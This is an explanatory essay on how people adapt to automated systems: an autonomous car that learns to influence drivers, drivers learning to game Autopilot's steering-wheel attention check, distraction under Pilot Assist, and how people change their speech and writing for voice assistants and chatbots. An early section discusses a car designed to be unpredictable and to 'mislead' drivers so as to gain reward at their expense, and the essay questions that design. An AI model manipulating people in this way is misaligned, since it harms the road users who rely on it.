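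In the test with people, 20 participants drove with each of three cars, meeting it 30 times on a highway and 30 times at an intersection. The original Stackelberg car and a version with random variation both slowed people at first, but participants learned to avoid this. The new car held people back more than either of the others in both settings (p < 0.001). At the intersection it also had fewer collisions than both, while on the highway it had about as many as the car with random variation. These comparisons use averages over the encounters. The evidence that the new car's influence lasted comes from plots and sample drives, such as one in which it still crossed the intersection first after 30 encounters. No published test compares people's first and last encounters with it.

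### Should a car be hard to predict?

The 2025 car's reward did not favor unpredictability, but participants rated the car harder to predict than the other two. They also felt they had to change their driving more. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* treats these responses as a sign of success, because people can plan around a car whose actions they can foresee.

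Other road users may reasonably see this unpredictability as a defect, because they rely on being able to tell what a car is about to do. Sagheb and colleagues acknowledge that designers typically want robots to reveal their intentions, whereas they propose robots that may "mislead" people. The belief-based method is the hardest to defend, because it is designed to keep a driver unsure whether the car is trying to avoid hitting her. If an elderly driver braked hard every time she saw the car, that would count as a success by the car's measure.

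The papers' partial reply is that people never drive exactly the same way twice, and that the random variation is limited to prevent collisions. The lower collision count at the intersection also suggests that a car can be harder to predict without being more dangerous, at least in a simulator with one other driver. The 2025 paper argues that robots will affect people whether or not designers plan for it. A car that keeps cutting in may teach drivers to be aggressive, and only a car that models this effect can avoid it. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* adds that cars that plan for their influence can change lanes and cross intersections more efficiently, and in many settings more safely.

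These are good reasons for a car to model how drivers adapt, but they don't show that it should use the model to keep its influence. Under the 2025 definition, a robot is influential if it changes a person's behavior and earns more reward by doing so, whether or not the person is better off. In the driving experiments, the car's reward rose as the driver's progress fell. Neither Virginia Tech study included questions about whether people trusted the car or would want to share a road with it.

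Some kinds of influence can work even when people understand them. In the same article, Sadigh describes a pricing scheme for self-driving taxis that offers passengers routes at different prices to spread traffic across the roads. A passenger who understands how the scheme works still has a reason to take the cheaper route.

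## Drivers who learn the limits of driver assistance

Drivers also adapt to the automation in their own cars. Many cars on sale can steer and hold their speed but still need a person to supervise them, so the software has to estimate whether the driver is paying attention. With practice, drivers can learn which behavior the software classifies as paying attention.

Road-safety researchers call changes of this kind "behavioral adaptation" and usually take the definition from the OECD's *Behavioural Adaptations to Changes in the Road Transport System* (1990). It covers behaviors that may follow a change to roads, vehicles or their users and that "were not intended by the initiators of the change" (quoted in Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios, 2026, *Behavioural adaptation in Advanced Driver Assistance Systems (ADAS) use*). For example, after a highway agency widens a bend to make it safer, drivers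 may start taking it faster.

The OECD's term overlaps with adapted behavior, but it covers only changes that the designers did not intend, whether or not the driver's values changed. Suppose a driver keeps a longer gap because her car beeps whenever she gets close to the one in front. This is adapted behavior, but the OECD's term does not apply because the designers wanted longer gaps.

### Anti-lock brakes and risk homeostasis

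Anti-lock brakes keep a car's wheels from locking during hard braking, so the driver can still steer. In the early 1980s, when few cars had them, researchers in Munich randomly assigned taxi drivers to cabs with and without them to test risk homeostasis theory, which holds that drivers keep their risk per hour constant. If the theory is right, better brakes will not reduce accidents in the long run, because drivers will offset the benefit by driving less carefully.

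The researchers collected accident data from 1981 to 1983 and studied the drivers' acceleration, behavior and attitudes in 1985 and 1986. *Improved safety through improved technical measures* lists six ways drivers compensated for the brakes. For instance, some paid less attention because they felt safer, and some overestimated how safe they were in certain conditions. But the theory requires drivers to compensate fully, so that the accident rate returns to its earlier level.

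*Risk Homeostasis Theory and Traffic Accident Data* (Evans, 1986) compared the theory with many kinds of accident data and found all of them incompatible with it. Wilde's reply, *Notes on the Interpretation of Traffic Accident Data and of Risk Homeostasis* (1986), argued that Evans's seven cases did not justify rejecting the theory, because some of the data were consistent with it and some were in error. The dispute continued in *Does risk homoeostasis theory have implications for road safety* (Wilde, Robertson and Pless), where the case for the theory includes evidence from countries that switched from driving on the left to driving on the right. Accidents fell for a while, because drivers were more cautious until they found the roads less dangerous than they had feared. This is good evidence that drivers respond to the risk they perceive, but they could do so without always restoring the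 old level of risk.

Later studies of anti-lock brakes disagree about whether drivers adapted to them. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite a 1997 study in which drivers with anti-lock brakes followed other cars more closely. The US road-safety regulator, NHTSA, found that in real traffic, drivers with anti-lock brakes did not drive faster, accelerate faster or press the brake pedal harder than other drivers, contrary to earlier results from test tracks. NHTSA also observed the speeds of passing cars and again found no sign of adaptation. These results may be compatible, since a driver can follow more closely or pay less attention without driving faster.

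Risk homeostasis would be an extreme case for a reward learner, because a driver would change her behavior with every improvement to her car while still accepting the same amount of risk. If the learner inferred how much she minds crashing from the distance she keeps from the car ahead, it could wrongly conclude that she was reckless when she followed more closely after getting better brakes. It could make the same mistake if drivers compensated only partly for such improvements.

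### A month with Autopilot

Tesla's Autopilot keeps a car in its lane at a set speed and slows it down behind other traffic. This is partial automation, which means the driver must keep watching the road and be ready to take over. Researchers at MIT and the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an American nonprofit, studied how 14 people learned to use it (Mueller, Gershon and colleagues, 2024, *Finding windows of opportunity*). They lent each participant a 2020 Tesla Model 3 for a month to use as their own car. None had used partial automation before, and all received 30 minutes of instruction in the parked car and an hour on the road. Cameras recorded their faces and hands, the car's screen and the road ahead.

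Autopilot monitored the driver's attention with a sensor that detected turning force on the steering wheel. A hand resting on the wheel did not register unless it moved the wheel slightly. When the sensor detected nothing for too long, a small gray icon and a flashing blue light appeared on the screen, with an instruction to apply slight turning force. This first stage was silent and could last about 15 seconds. If the driver still did nothing, the icon turned red and the car sounded one tone, then two, then a continuous one. When the tone became continuous, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of Autopilot for the rest of the trip. The driver could stop the sequence earlier by nudging the wheel, turning one of its scroll wheels or pressing a stalk.

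Over 12,161 miles with Autopilot on, the participants received 3,858 reminders, 98% of which ended at the silent stage. The weekly figures changed as follows, with rates per 1,000 miles estimated by a statistical model:

| Week | First-stage reminders | Rate | Escalated reminders | Rate | Lockouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 793 | 262 | 38 | 4.2 | 9 |
| 2 | 866 | 284 | 17 | 2.5 | 4 |
| 3 | 1,023 | 328 | 8 | 2.1 | 2 |
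| 4 | 1,104 | 331 | 9 | 1.5 | 1 |

From the first week to the fourth, the rate of first-stage reminders rose by 26% and the rate of escalated ones fell by 64%. Mueller and her co-authors had thought this might happen, because earlier research suggested that people quickly learn roughly how long they have before a reminder, and regular users had said in a survey that reminders were only mildly annoying but lockouts were much worse. A driver who knows the sequence can let the silent icon appear and stop it before the first tone.

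The participants seem to have learned mainly how much time they had after a reminder began. If they had been trying to avoid reminders altogether, they could have nudged the wheel every so often, which would have made first-stage reminders rarer. The average first-stage reminder lasted three seconds, well short of the limit.

The researchers coded video of each reminder and the ten seconds before and after it. Around first-stage reminders, the share of time drivers had no hands on the wheel rose by 33 percentage points between the first and fourth weeks. The share of time they spent looking away from the road at something other than the screen rose by 9 points, and so did the share they spent on activities unrelated to driving. After a reminder stopped, drivers took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner than in the first week.

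In both the first week and the fourth, drivers whose hands were off the wheel when a reminder began took 2.8 seconds to put one back. First-stage reminders did get shorter, by about 0.4 seconds, which may be why the study's abstract describes people as learning to respond more quickly. Perhaps the reminders got shorter because drivers had become surer of what to do once a hand was on the wheel.

### What a nudge of the wheel shows

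In the first week, drivers already had their hands on the wheel at the start of 80% of reminders, but were not moving it enough for the sensor to detect them. By the fourth week, the figure had fallen to 43%.

Combining these percentages with the weekly rates gives a rough breakdown of the 26% rise. First-stage reminders that began with a hand on the wheel fell from about 210 to 142 per 1,000 miles. Those that began with both hands off, the kind the system was built to give, more than tripled, from about 52 to 189. These estimates assume that the reminders with usable video were typical of the rest.

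Autopilot's designers treated a nudge of the steering wheel as a sign that the driver was paying attention. In the first week, a nudge that ended a reminder usually came from a driver who had been holding the wheel all along. By the fourth week, it came more often from a driver who had let go and knew when to touch the wheel again, but the sensor measured the same small turning force in both cases.

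A made-up example shows how this affects an observation model. Suppose half of all reminders reach a distracted driver. At first, an attentive driver nudges the wheel within five seconds 90% of the time, and a distracted one only 30% of the time. A quick nudge then raises the probability that the driver is attentive from 50% to 75%. Once distracted drivers have learned the timing, they too respond that quickly 90% of the time, and a quick nudge leaves the probability at 50%. Software that kept the old response rates would still calculate 75%. If it treated ten quick nudges in a row as independent evidence, it would calculate a probability of nearly 100% that a distracted driver was attentive.

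Autopilot responded to a nudge only by ending the reminder. But an engineer who judged the safeguard only by the car's own records could make a similar mistake. The escalated reminders had become 64% less frequent, which suggests that the drivers were learning to pay attention. Only the researchers' cameras showed that drivers were taking their hands off the wheel and their eyes off the road more.

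The nudge was a poor signal of attention even before anyone learned to exploit it. A driver can hold the wheel steady on a straight road while watching the traffic closely, and the sensor will register nothing. She then learns from the reminder to wiggle the wheel, although she was already paying attention. In IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), the institute's president, David Harkey, warned against training people to think that "paying attention means nudging the steering wheel every few seconds". In 3% of cases, participants moved the wheel with a knee or another part of the body, and in 14% they used the scroll wheels.

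The reminder could draw attention away from driving. People looked at the road 77% of the time before a first-stage reminder, but only 56% while it was on, because they were looking at the screen. Afterwards, the figure rose to 74%.

These results don't show that the participants cared less about safety in the fourth week than in the first. They may always have wanted to check their phones on an empty highway, and learned how to do it without losing Autopilot. Growing trust in the steering probably contributed too, though the study did not measure it. But trust alone would have given drivers no reason to cut the alarms short, so the fall in escalated reminders suggests that they had also learned how the alarms worked.

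Mueller and colleagues see some benefit in the change, because drivers went from a few long lapses of attention to many short ones, and long lapses are more dangerous. IIHS points out that short lapses can also become so frequent that the attention between them has little value. It isn't clear from the study which effect is larger, because it did not measure crash risk or how much attention drivers paid over whole trips.

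The evidence that lockouts deter people is weaker than it looks in the table. Four drivers accounted for all 16 lockouts, and one of them had 12, so the weekly decline could be mostly due to that one driver. Three of the four tried to switch Autopilot back on after a lockout, two of them within two seconds on one occasion, so at least some may not have understood what had happened.

The study had only 14 participants, 12 of them men, so a few drivers could have shaped the other results as well. The average participant received 276 reminders, with a standard deviation of 381. The statistical model used a separate base rate of reminders for each driver but assumed the same trend for everyone, so it may understate the uncertainty. The study also had no comparison group, and participants were getting used to the car at the same time as Autopilot. The researchers also didn't know whether participants'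 habits had settled by the fourth week.

### Three groups with Pilot Assist

A parallel study by the same two institutions compared drivers' behavior with and without the automation. For *Rinse and repeat*, Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues (2024) lent a 2017 Volvo S90 to 29 people around Boston for four weeks each. The car's Pilot Assist system also combined steering with speed control and required hands on the wheel. The researchers coded how often people driving on highways ate, groomed themselves, handled a phone or did anything else that took their eyes and hands.

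Volvo's dealers updated the cars' software twice between 2016 and 2019, so the researchers split the participants into three groups. Group A drove before either update. Group B drove after the first, which kept the automatic steering on in more places. Group C drove after a further update that made the hands-on-wheel warnings more urgent. The table gives the percentage of driving time that people in each group spent on distracting activities:

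| Group | Pilot Assist, weeks 1–2 | Pilot Assist, weeks 3–4 | Manual, weeks 1–2 | Manual, weeks 3–4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A (10 people) | 5.7 | 18.8 | 12.1 | 16.8 |
| B (10 people) | 7.4 | 24.7 | 12.8 | 9.6 |
| C (9 people) | 31.8 | 33.7 | 15.2 | 18.7 |

For groups A and B, a human model fitted to the first two weeks would have predicted that people were less distracted with Pilot Assist than without it, but in the last two weeks they were more distracted with it. For group C, a model fitted to the same weeks would have stayed roughly accurate, because people were distracted about a third of the time from the start.

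People in group A came to spend more time handling their phones and took both hands off the wheel 6.2% of the time, up from 0.5%. People in group B almost never let go of the wheel and used electronics less than before, but they spent 24% of their time with Pilot Assist on things like eating and grooming, up from 1%.

These percentages are based on little driving. In the last two weeks, group B used Pilot Assist for 0.6 hours in total and group A for one hour, so group B's 24% amounts to less than ten minutes. The overall rise in distraction was statistically significant only in group B, where the plausible range for the increase in the odds of distraction ran from 1.2-fold to almost 16-fold.

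The new software may not be the reason for group C's behavior, because the group also differed in other ways. The researchers had recruited people who drove more on highways, and group C drove more than twice as many hours as either other group. Its training emphasized the benefits of the automation, whereas the other groups had heard more about its limits. The journal version, *Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* (Reagan, Cicchino and colleagues, 2025), suggests that people who often drive where the system works well may adapt sooner. If so, even the first two weeks were too late to observe how group C behaved before it adapted.

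Unlike the Autopilot study, this one has manual driving as a baseline, but the comparison is imperfect because participants chose when to switch Pilot Assist on. They may have used it on easier stretches of road, where they would have been more willing to eat or pick up a phone even without it. This could explain some of the gap between the two modes. It is less likely to explain why the gap reversed in groups A and B, unless people also changed where they used the system.

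### Cars that let the driver steer

How a car responds to steering may influence whether people steer while driver assistance is on. With Ford's BlueCruise and Nissan's ProPILOT Assist, a driver can move the car within its lane and the automation stays on. With Tesla's Autopilot and General Motors' Super Cruise, the same movement turns off lane centering, and Tesla drivers then have to turn it back on themselves.

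IIHS's *Partial automation that allows some manual steering may help keep drivers engaged* (2024) describes an online survey of 1,260 people who regularly used partial automation. They watched videos of highway driving with the automation on and said what they would do. In one video, the car came up on a pickup truck whose trailer was weaving in and out of its lane. Owners of systems that allowed shared steering were less inclined to stay hands-free here, with a likelihood 48% lower than that of the other owners. When the trailer held steady but touched the lane line, their likelihood was 40% lower. On an empty road, the two groups were about equally likely to say they would keep their hands off the wheel, though owners of shared-steering systems were 36% more likely to say they would steer to one side.

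Most people in both groups, including the group whose system turned off, believed that their system stayed on when they steered, so their stated beliefs don't explain the difference well. Alexandra Mueller, who led the study, suggests that people become less inclined to intervene when they have to reactivate the system each time. A driver could develop this habit through many small annoyances without being able to describe how her car works.

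This explanation is plausible but untested. People chose which car to buy, so Ford or Nissan owners may differ from Tesla or General Motors owners in ways unrelated to steering. The survey also recorded what people said they would do rather than what they did. The comparison is at least not simply between hands-free and hands-on systems, because each group included one of each.

If the answers do reflect how people drive, a reward learner could misjudge the owners of the less cooperative systems. A Tesla driver who passes the trailer without steering away may dislike being near it as much as a Ford driver who moves over. But steering would turn off her automation, so not steering away is weaker evidence that she feels comfortable. A learner would have to account for this before comparing the two drivers.

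### Obeying, ignoring and switching off warnings

When a car stops beeping, its driver may have become more careful, or may have switched off the warnings, for example. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios interviewed 60 Australian drivers by telephone about the assistance systems in their cars. One kept farther back from other vehicles to avoid setting off the collision warning. Others switched off speed or lane warnings that annoyed them, and some left the warnings on but ignored them. One driver, who sometimes let go of the wheel, said that "the car beeps me about it after a kilometre of driving".

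Some habits followed drivers into other cars. One driver who was used to a blind-spot light tended to assume, in a car without one, that the lane was clear because no light came on. Another nearly reversed into a pole after forgetting that their son's car had no parking sensors. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios also cite a 2019 study by Miller and Boyle, in which people who had driven with lane-keeping assistance kept taking long glances off the road after returning to manual control. A learner that observed such a driver only in the second car would have no evidence of where the habit came from.

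One participant normally drove 10 km/h below the speed limit but set her adaptive cruise control, which holds a chosen speed and slows for traffic, to the limit. A system inferring her preferred speed would get a different result from her manual driving than from her cruise control setting. She may feel safer with the automation on, or she may leave a margin when driving manually because her speed varies. Under either explanation, her values could be the same whether or not she is using the automation.

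These accounts show the range of people's responses, but not how common each one is or when it began. The interviews covered many kinds of assistance, and some participants had hardly used theirs. Experiments on particular systems have also produced conflicting results. Kim and Oviedo-Trespalacios cite two studies in which people with adaptive cruise control paid less attention to the road, one that found no significant change in speed or following distance, and another that found no increase in secondary activities but slower reactions in critical situations.

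### Cameras and crashes

The Teslas in the Autopilot study had a camera facing the driver, but their 2021 and 2022 versions of Autopilot did not use it to monitor attention. The study therefore provides little direct evidence about systems that track a driver's eyes or head. Looking at the road is closer to real supervision than pressing on the wheel, so a camera-based check should be harder to pass with an empty gesture. A driver could still learn how long she can look away before an alarm starts, or face the road while thinking about something else. Mueller and colleagues note that no technology on the market can determine what a driver is thinking.

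They suggest starting reminders earlier and escalating them faster, and perhaps adjusting both to how often a driver has recently needed them. This would shorten the time she can safely ignore the car, but she could learn the new rule too. Reagan and colleagues cite interviews in which some Tesla owners described going further and defeating the sensors to avoid the alerts.

In 2024, Reagan and colleagues considered it unclear whether partial automation made people safer. The fatal crashes that investigators had examined often involved inattention, but those crashes were not representative of all cars with the technology. IIHS's *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* (2020) reported that field tests suggested a safety benefit from adaptive cruise control, but that neither field tests nor the insurance claims available at the time showed a similar benefit from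 adding lane centering. Eating with one hand is presumably safer when the car is steering, but the net effect on safety depends on how much more often people do it.

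## How people speak to voice assistants

People adjust how they speak to voice assistants, but the adjustment can backfire. When an assistant gets a word wrong, people often repeat it slowly and carefully, as they would for someone who is hard of hearing, and this can make a second mistake more likely.

Assistants such as Siri and Alexa depend on a speech recognizer, a program that turns sound into words. Engineers fit it to recordings of people speaking, paired with transcripts. In the classic design, the program learns how each small unit of speech tends to sound and which words tend to follow one another. Given a new recording, it looks for the words that maximize

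P(sound | words) · P(words)

The first factor is an observation model, with the words a person means in place of hidden values. Many newer recognizers convert sound directly to text, but they also learn from recordings. In both cases, engineers assume that people will pronounce words to the device much as the speakers in the recordings did, which is a version of the stationarity assumption.

### Repeating a word after an error

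*Modeling global and focal hyperarticulation during human–computer error resolution* (Oviatt, Levow and colleagues, 1998) pointed out that developers mostly trained speech recognizers on recordings of error-free sessions, in which people never had to correct a machine. To study how people make these corrections, the researchers had them use a simulated system that made errors on purpose, then compared how they said the same words before and after each error.

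People hyperarticulated, meaning they switched to slower, more careful pronunciation. In earlier experiments that Oviatt and colleagues summarize, repetitions lasted 12% longer on average and contained 92% more pauses, and pause duration rose by 75%. Speech slowed about equally whether the system made errors in 6.5% or 20% of utterances. Only the higher error rate also led people to pronounce consonants more crisply, for example by sounding the second "t" in "twenty", and to end on a falling pitch. The researchers therefore proposed a two-stage model, in which timing changes first and pronunciation and pitch change once errors become frequent.

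Speaking more clearly is a reasonable thing to try because it helps human listeners, but it can fail with a speech recognizer, as a made-up example shows. The vowel in "bed" is usually longer than the one in "bet". Suppose a recognizer distinguishes the two words only by vowel length, which in its training recordings averages 130 milliseconds for "bet" and 170 for "bed", with a standard deviation of 20 for each. If the words are equally common, it will choose "bed" whenever the vowel lasts more than 150 milliseconds. A person who says "bet" as the speakers in the recordings did will get "bed" 16% of the time. If she repeats the word with a vowel 12% longer, the error rate rises to 41%. If that fails too and she makes the vowel 25% longer than in her first attempt, the error rate reaches 73%.

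The same slowing would help someone who meant "bed", reducing the error rate from 16% to 2% with the first repetition. Slow speech makes recognition worse when the recognizer uses length to tell words apart and the lengthened word sounds like a different one.

Oviatt and colleagues call this loop a "cycle of recognition failure". They cite a 1992 study that linked hyperarticulation to more recognition errors, but that link is only partial evidence for the loop. A phrase that has failed once is probably harder to recognize than average, so it might fail again even if the person repeated it exactly. One error can also lead to others, because the recognizer uses the wrong word to predict the next ones. Cohn and Zellou, in *Prosodic Differences in Human- and Alexa-Directed Speech, but Similar Local Intelligibility Adjustments*, say more cautiously that some studies have found that some recognizers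 do worse on hyperarticulated speech.

Training on a wider range of speakers might not break the loop. Unlike an accent, hyperarticulation can start and stop from one utterance to the next, and Oviatt and colleagues consider such abrupt changes harder for a recognizer to handle. The design of the conversation also matters. Litman, Hirschberg and Swerts note in *Corrections in Spoken Dialogue Systems* that users become unsure how to respond when a system presents wrong information as correct.

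### The same sentences for a person and a device

Most early studies of corrections had no human listener for comparison, so they could not show whether people treat a machine's errors differently from a person's. Linguists at the University of California, Davis, ran experiments comparing device-directed speech, meaning speech addressed to a machine, with speech to a person when everything else is the same.

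In *Acoustic-phonetic properties of Siri- and human-directed speech* (Cohn, Segedin and Zellou, 2022), 61 people read sentences such as "The word is Todd" aloud in a soundproof booth. They believed they were talking to Siri for half of the session and to a woman named Melissa for the other half, but both voices were recordings. After each sentence, a screen showed the word the listener had supposedly heard, which might be "Todd" or "Tad", and the participant repeated the sentence. Siri and Melissa appeared to mishear equally often, in 14% of trials for 30 participants and in 61% for the other 31.

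Cohn and Zellou used a similar task with 53 people, Alexa's voice and errors in half the trials. The table gives the differences between device-directed speech and speech to the human voice:

| | Siri, few errors | Siri, many errors | Alexa, errors in half the trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loudness | Louder, increasingly so | Grew louder over time | No difference |
| Average pitch | No difference | Fell over time | Higher |
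| Pitch variation | Smaller | Grew over time | Greater |
| Speed | No difference in vowel length | No difference in vowel length | Slower |
| Vowel clarity | Clearer after one type of error | No difference | No difference |

Most of these differences are small. In the Siri experiment with few errors, people spoke to Siri 1.6 decibels above the average for the two listeners, which implies a gap of about 3.3 decibels. Pitch range differed by about a quarter of a semitone (a semitone is the step between neighboring piano keys). With Alexa, the estimated effects were 0.03 semitones for pitch and 0.03 syllables per second for speaking rate, or about 1% of the speed of the recorded voices. People in the Alexa study changed their speech more when they went from reading the words alone to talking with either listener, raising their pitch by 0.83 semitones and their loudness by 2.6 decibels. Part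 of that change may come from practice, since the reading always came first, but having a listener seems to have mattered much more than whether the listener was a machine.

The difference in vowel clarity deserves little weight because it was one of many comparisons and appeared only after Siri got a final consonant wrong. In the experiment with few errors, that happened four times per person.

The direction of the effects also varies. People's pitch went up with Alexa but down with Siri, perhaps because they drifted toward the Siri voice, which was about four semitones lower than Melissa's. Cohn and colleagues call this explanation speculative, and it does not fit the Alexa study, where the device's voice was also lower than the human's. Earlier comparisons they review differ on speed, with longer vowels in one study of speech to computers and shorter vowels in another. Adjusting a speech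 recognizer for the way people talk to one device could therefore make it less accurate for another.

### Before and after the first mistake

People seem to expect a voice assistant to misunderstand them even before it has done so. When 23 other students rated how well each speaker in the Siri study would understand them, they placed Siri about 40 points below Melissa on a 100-point scale, after hearing only a few short recordings. Cohn and Mengesha (2024), in *African American English speakers’ pitch variation and rate adjustments*, asked people to imagine talking to a voice assistant, a friend or relative, and a stranger. Participants spoke more slowly and with less pitch variation to the imagined assistant, even though it could not have misheard them.

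The Siri experiments give a less clear picture of how people speak in their first sentence, because the analysis estimated averages and trends over each half of the session. When errors were rare, people spoke louder to Siri than to the human listener overall, and the gap widened. When errors were frequent, there was no detectable gap overall, but one emerged as the session went on. Cohn and colleagues had suspected that expectations matter most when errors are rare, because frequent errors give people real evidence about both listeners. The results fit this idea, but the researchers analyzed the two groups separately, so the contrast between them is weak evidence.

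People mostly responded to errors by the device and the human in the same way. In the Alexa study, they became slightly louder, slower and higher-pitched with both, and pronounced some vowels more distinctly. In the Siri study, they lengthened the vowel when either listener had misheard it, but not when the listener had misheard the final consonant. So people often correct the specific sound that caused the problem, rather than just slowing down.

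Children may adapt their speech to voice assistants differently from adults. In *Children and adults produce distinct technology- and human-directed speech*, Cohn, Barreda and colleagues compared speech to a real person with speech to an Alexa smart speaker. Both age groups spoke for longer and at a higher pitch to the device, but the children raised their pitch more, and raised it further after a staged error.

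### Changing accent and dialect

Some people feel that they have to change their dialect when they talk to voice assistants, which is a bigger change than speaking slowly. *I don’t Think These Devices are Very Culturally Sensitive* (Mengesha, Heldreth and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of speech recognizers from five large companies that found error rates up to twice as high for African American speakers as for white speakers. In a Newswise press release, Zion Mengesha said that four in ten words from Black men were transcribed wrongly.

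For the 2021 study, 30 African American users kept a two-week diary of their experiences with voice technology. Twenty-eight said they changed how they spoke to get better results. One explained that it usually works to "talk real clear, and don't use slang words like my regular talk". Another objected that "I have to change how I speak and who I am". Two thirds of the 30 said that making such changes bothered them. Scientific American's *Speech Recognition Tech Is Yet Another Example of Bias* quotes Halcyon Lawrence, a professor with a Trinidad and Tobagonian accent, who says she doesn't "get to negotiate with these devices" unless she adapts her language.

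The figure of 28 in 30 does not apply to African American users in general, because the researchers chose people who already experienced errors and blamed them on the way they spoke. The researchers also relied on what people reported and did not measure their speech, so the study can't show whether people dropped features of their dialect or mainly spoke more clearly. When asked whether they had to change because the technology doesn't understand people of their racial group, 15 of 28 agreed and 9 disagreed.

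Some of the changes people make when speaking to voice assistants may have become routine. Cohn and Mengesha found that African American English speakers adjusted their speech for an imagined assistant regardless of how often they reported experiencing recognition errors.

### Mistaking the changed speech for a preference

A learner that assumed people speak to the assistant the way they prefer to speak could conclude from these recordings that the 28 diary keepers like to speak slowly, avoid slang and use standard English. Suppose it estimates how much a user likes her dialect from how often she uses it with the assistant. Speaking in her dialect is worth 1 more to her than speaking standard English, and a successful command is worth 5. The assistant gets 60% of commands right in her dialect and 90% in standard English. The dialect has an expected value of 1 + 0.6 · 5 = 4, and standard English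 has 0.9 · 5 = 4.5. With β = 1, the Boltzmann formula predicts that she will use her dialect 38% of the time.

A learner that ignores recognition errors will infer that she prefers standard English by 0.5, but she would use her dialect 73% of the time if the assistant recognized both equally well. The company could partly correct this mistake by measuring how often its recognizer fails on each dialect. But it would also need to know how much she cares about a successful command and what error rates she expects, because she acts on those expectations and they may be out of date.

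The misreading can also affect the recognizer if a company retrains it on users' recordings, which will contain less of the dialect than people speak at home. Users who give up and type leave no recordings. The recognizer may then improve on the adapted speech but stay poor on the dialect, so that people have to keep adapting. The company's records could still show falling error rates, because users have changed how they speak. Similarly, Autopilot's escalated reminders became rarer while drivers watched the road less.

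Systems that respond to a person's tone or accent can make more kinds of mistakes. *Personalization Without Stereotyping* (2026) describes benchmarks that test whether speech models can use cues such as emotion, accent and age to tailor their answers. Such a model might mistake loudness for anger when a person is speaking up because she expects a recognition error, or mistake a deliberately flattened pitch for boredom. It could also misjudge where a person comes from if she has put on a different accent to use it.

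### Newer assistants

These experiments don't show whether people still speak this way to assistants built on large language models. The Siri study used a synthetic voice that Apple has since updated, and its listeners followed a script. With more natural voices and fewer errors, people might expect less trouble and speak more as they would to a friend. Cohn and colleagues cite a 2008 study in which people's careful pronunciation continued after an error but eventually faded. But people spoke more loudly to Siri than to Melissa even though the two made equally few mistakes, so better recognition alone may not end the habit.

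The way people speak to devices may also help an assistant that listens without a wake word work out whether a sentence is meant for it. *Selective Attention System (SAS)* (2026) reviews detectors built for this purpose, including one from 2018 with an equal error rate of 5.2%. This means that, at the setting where the two error rates are equal, it misses 5.2% of the speech meant for the device and wrongly accepts 5.2% of other speech. That detector combines the sound of the voice with other information from the speech recognizer, so its accuracy doesn't measure how distinctive the voice alone is.

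*Do Audio LLMs Listen Before They Act?* (2026) tests language models that take in sound directly and can act on spoken commands. Because a bystander might say the same words as the user, it keeps the wording of each command fixed and varies the speaker and setting. The results show a gap between recognizing a command and using the sound to decide whether to carry it out. If developers close this gap by training models on how people have spoken to devices in the past, an assistant may ignore a user who talks to it as she would to a friend. She would then have a reason to go back to the old way of speaking.

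## How people write to chatbots

A customer might write to a travel company's human agent, "Hello, could you help me find a flight to Rome and a hotel for the first week of May?" She might ask the company's chatbot for the same thing by typing "rome flight hotel may 1-7". A program trained on messages like the first may do worse on messages like the second. Yet companies typically develop customer-service chatbots from old transcripts of customers writing to human agents. They assume that customers will write to the chatbot the way they wrote to people, which is a version of the stationarity assumption.

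### Messages to human agents and to a chatbot

Two Amazon researchers, Zhang and Yu (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, compared real customer messages to human agents with messages to chatbots built on large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue it. They had one such model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, score each message from 1 to 5 on six qualities. The table shows how messages to humans differed from messages to chatbots:

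| Quality | Messages to humans | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Politeness and formality | 14.5% higher | < 0.001 |
| Grammar | 5.3% higher | < 0.001 |
| Variety of vocabulary | 1.4% higher | 0.04 |
| Informativeness | 0.5% lower | 0.54 |
| Clarity | 0.5% lower | 0.40 |
| Strength of emotion | 0.9% lower | 0.26 |

Customers wrote more bluntly and less grammatically to the chatbot, but gave it about as much information. Zhang and Yu also describe the messages to the chatbot as shorter, though they published no scores for length.

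The data are private, so nobody else can check the comparison, and the researchers published no human ratings to compare with the model's scores. If the model scores everyone too low, the comparison between the two groups is still fair. But if it gives a message without capital letters lower scores for both grammar and politeness, the first two rows partly measure the same thing. Zhang and Yu also did not follow the same customers over time or assign them at random to a human or a chatbot, so people who reached a human agent may have had different problems, or may write politely to everyone.

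There is better evidence that customers write differently depending on who they believe is reading. Goethe University Frankfurt's *AI and employees in tandem* summarizes research on a customer-service chatbot that handed requests it couldn't answer to human employees. Customers who knew about the employees wrote in a more human-oriented style because they wanted to make a good impression. According to Zhang and Yu, who review the same research, these customers wrote longer messages with more complex sentences and a higher share of function words such as "the" and "of".

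The more complex language also meant that the chatbot could handle fewer requests on its own. Whether software handles a polite, complete sentence more easily than a few blunt words depends on which kind of message the engineers built it for.

### Training on rewritten messages

Zhang and Yu tested whether the difference in style affects how well a program can identify what a customer wants. They trained Mistral-7B, a small language model, on 13,000 opening messages to human agents, each labeled with the customer's reason for writing, and tested it on 1,357 messages to chatbots. To help the model handle varied styles better, they had Claude rewrite the training messages in two ways, as terse messages with worse grammar and no courtesies, and as "enriched" ones with better grammar, more courtesy and a richer vocabulary. They also tried having Claude rewrite the incoming messages to look more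 like messages to humans, without retraining the model.

| What the researchers changed | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|
| Trained on the originals and both sets of rewrites | +2.9% |
| Trained on the enriched rewrites alone | −1.8% |
| Trained on the terse rewrites alone | −2.6% |
| Rewrote customers' messages at the time of use | −1.9% |

These changes are relative to the accuracy of the model trained on the originals, but the paper doesn't give that accuracy. Since accuracy can't exceed 100%, the 2.9% gain amounts to at most 38 of the 1,357 test messages.

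Surprisingly, training the model on terse messages made it worse at reading terse messages. Zhang and Yu attribute this to the narrow range of styles in that training set. Another likely reason is that the terse rewrites used for training were blunter and plainer than customers' real messages to chatbots. The real messages scored about 13% lower on politeness and about 1% lower on vocabulary than messages to humans, while the rewrites scored 19% and 13% lower.

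The mixed training set scored on average 44.5% higher on politeness than the originals, so its success did not come from resembling chatbot messages either. Zhang and Yu argue that training on varied styles makes a model less sensitive to style, which fits this result. But the mixed set was larger because it combined the other three, and they did not test a single-style set of the same size. Some of the gain may come from the additional training data.

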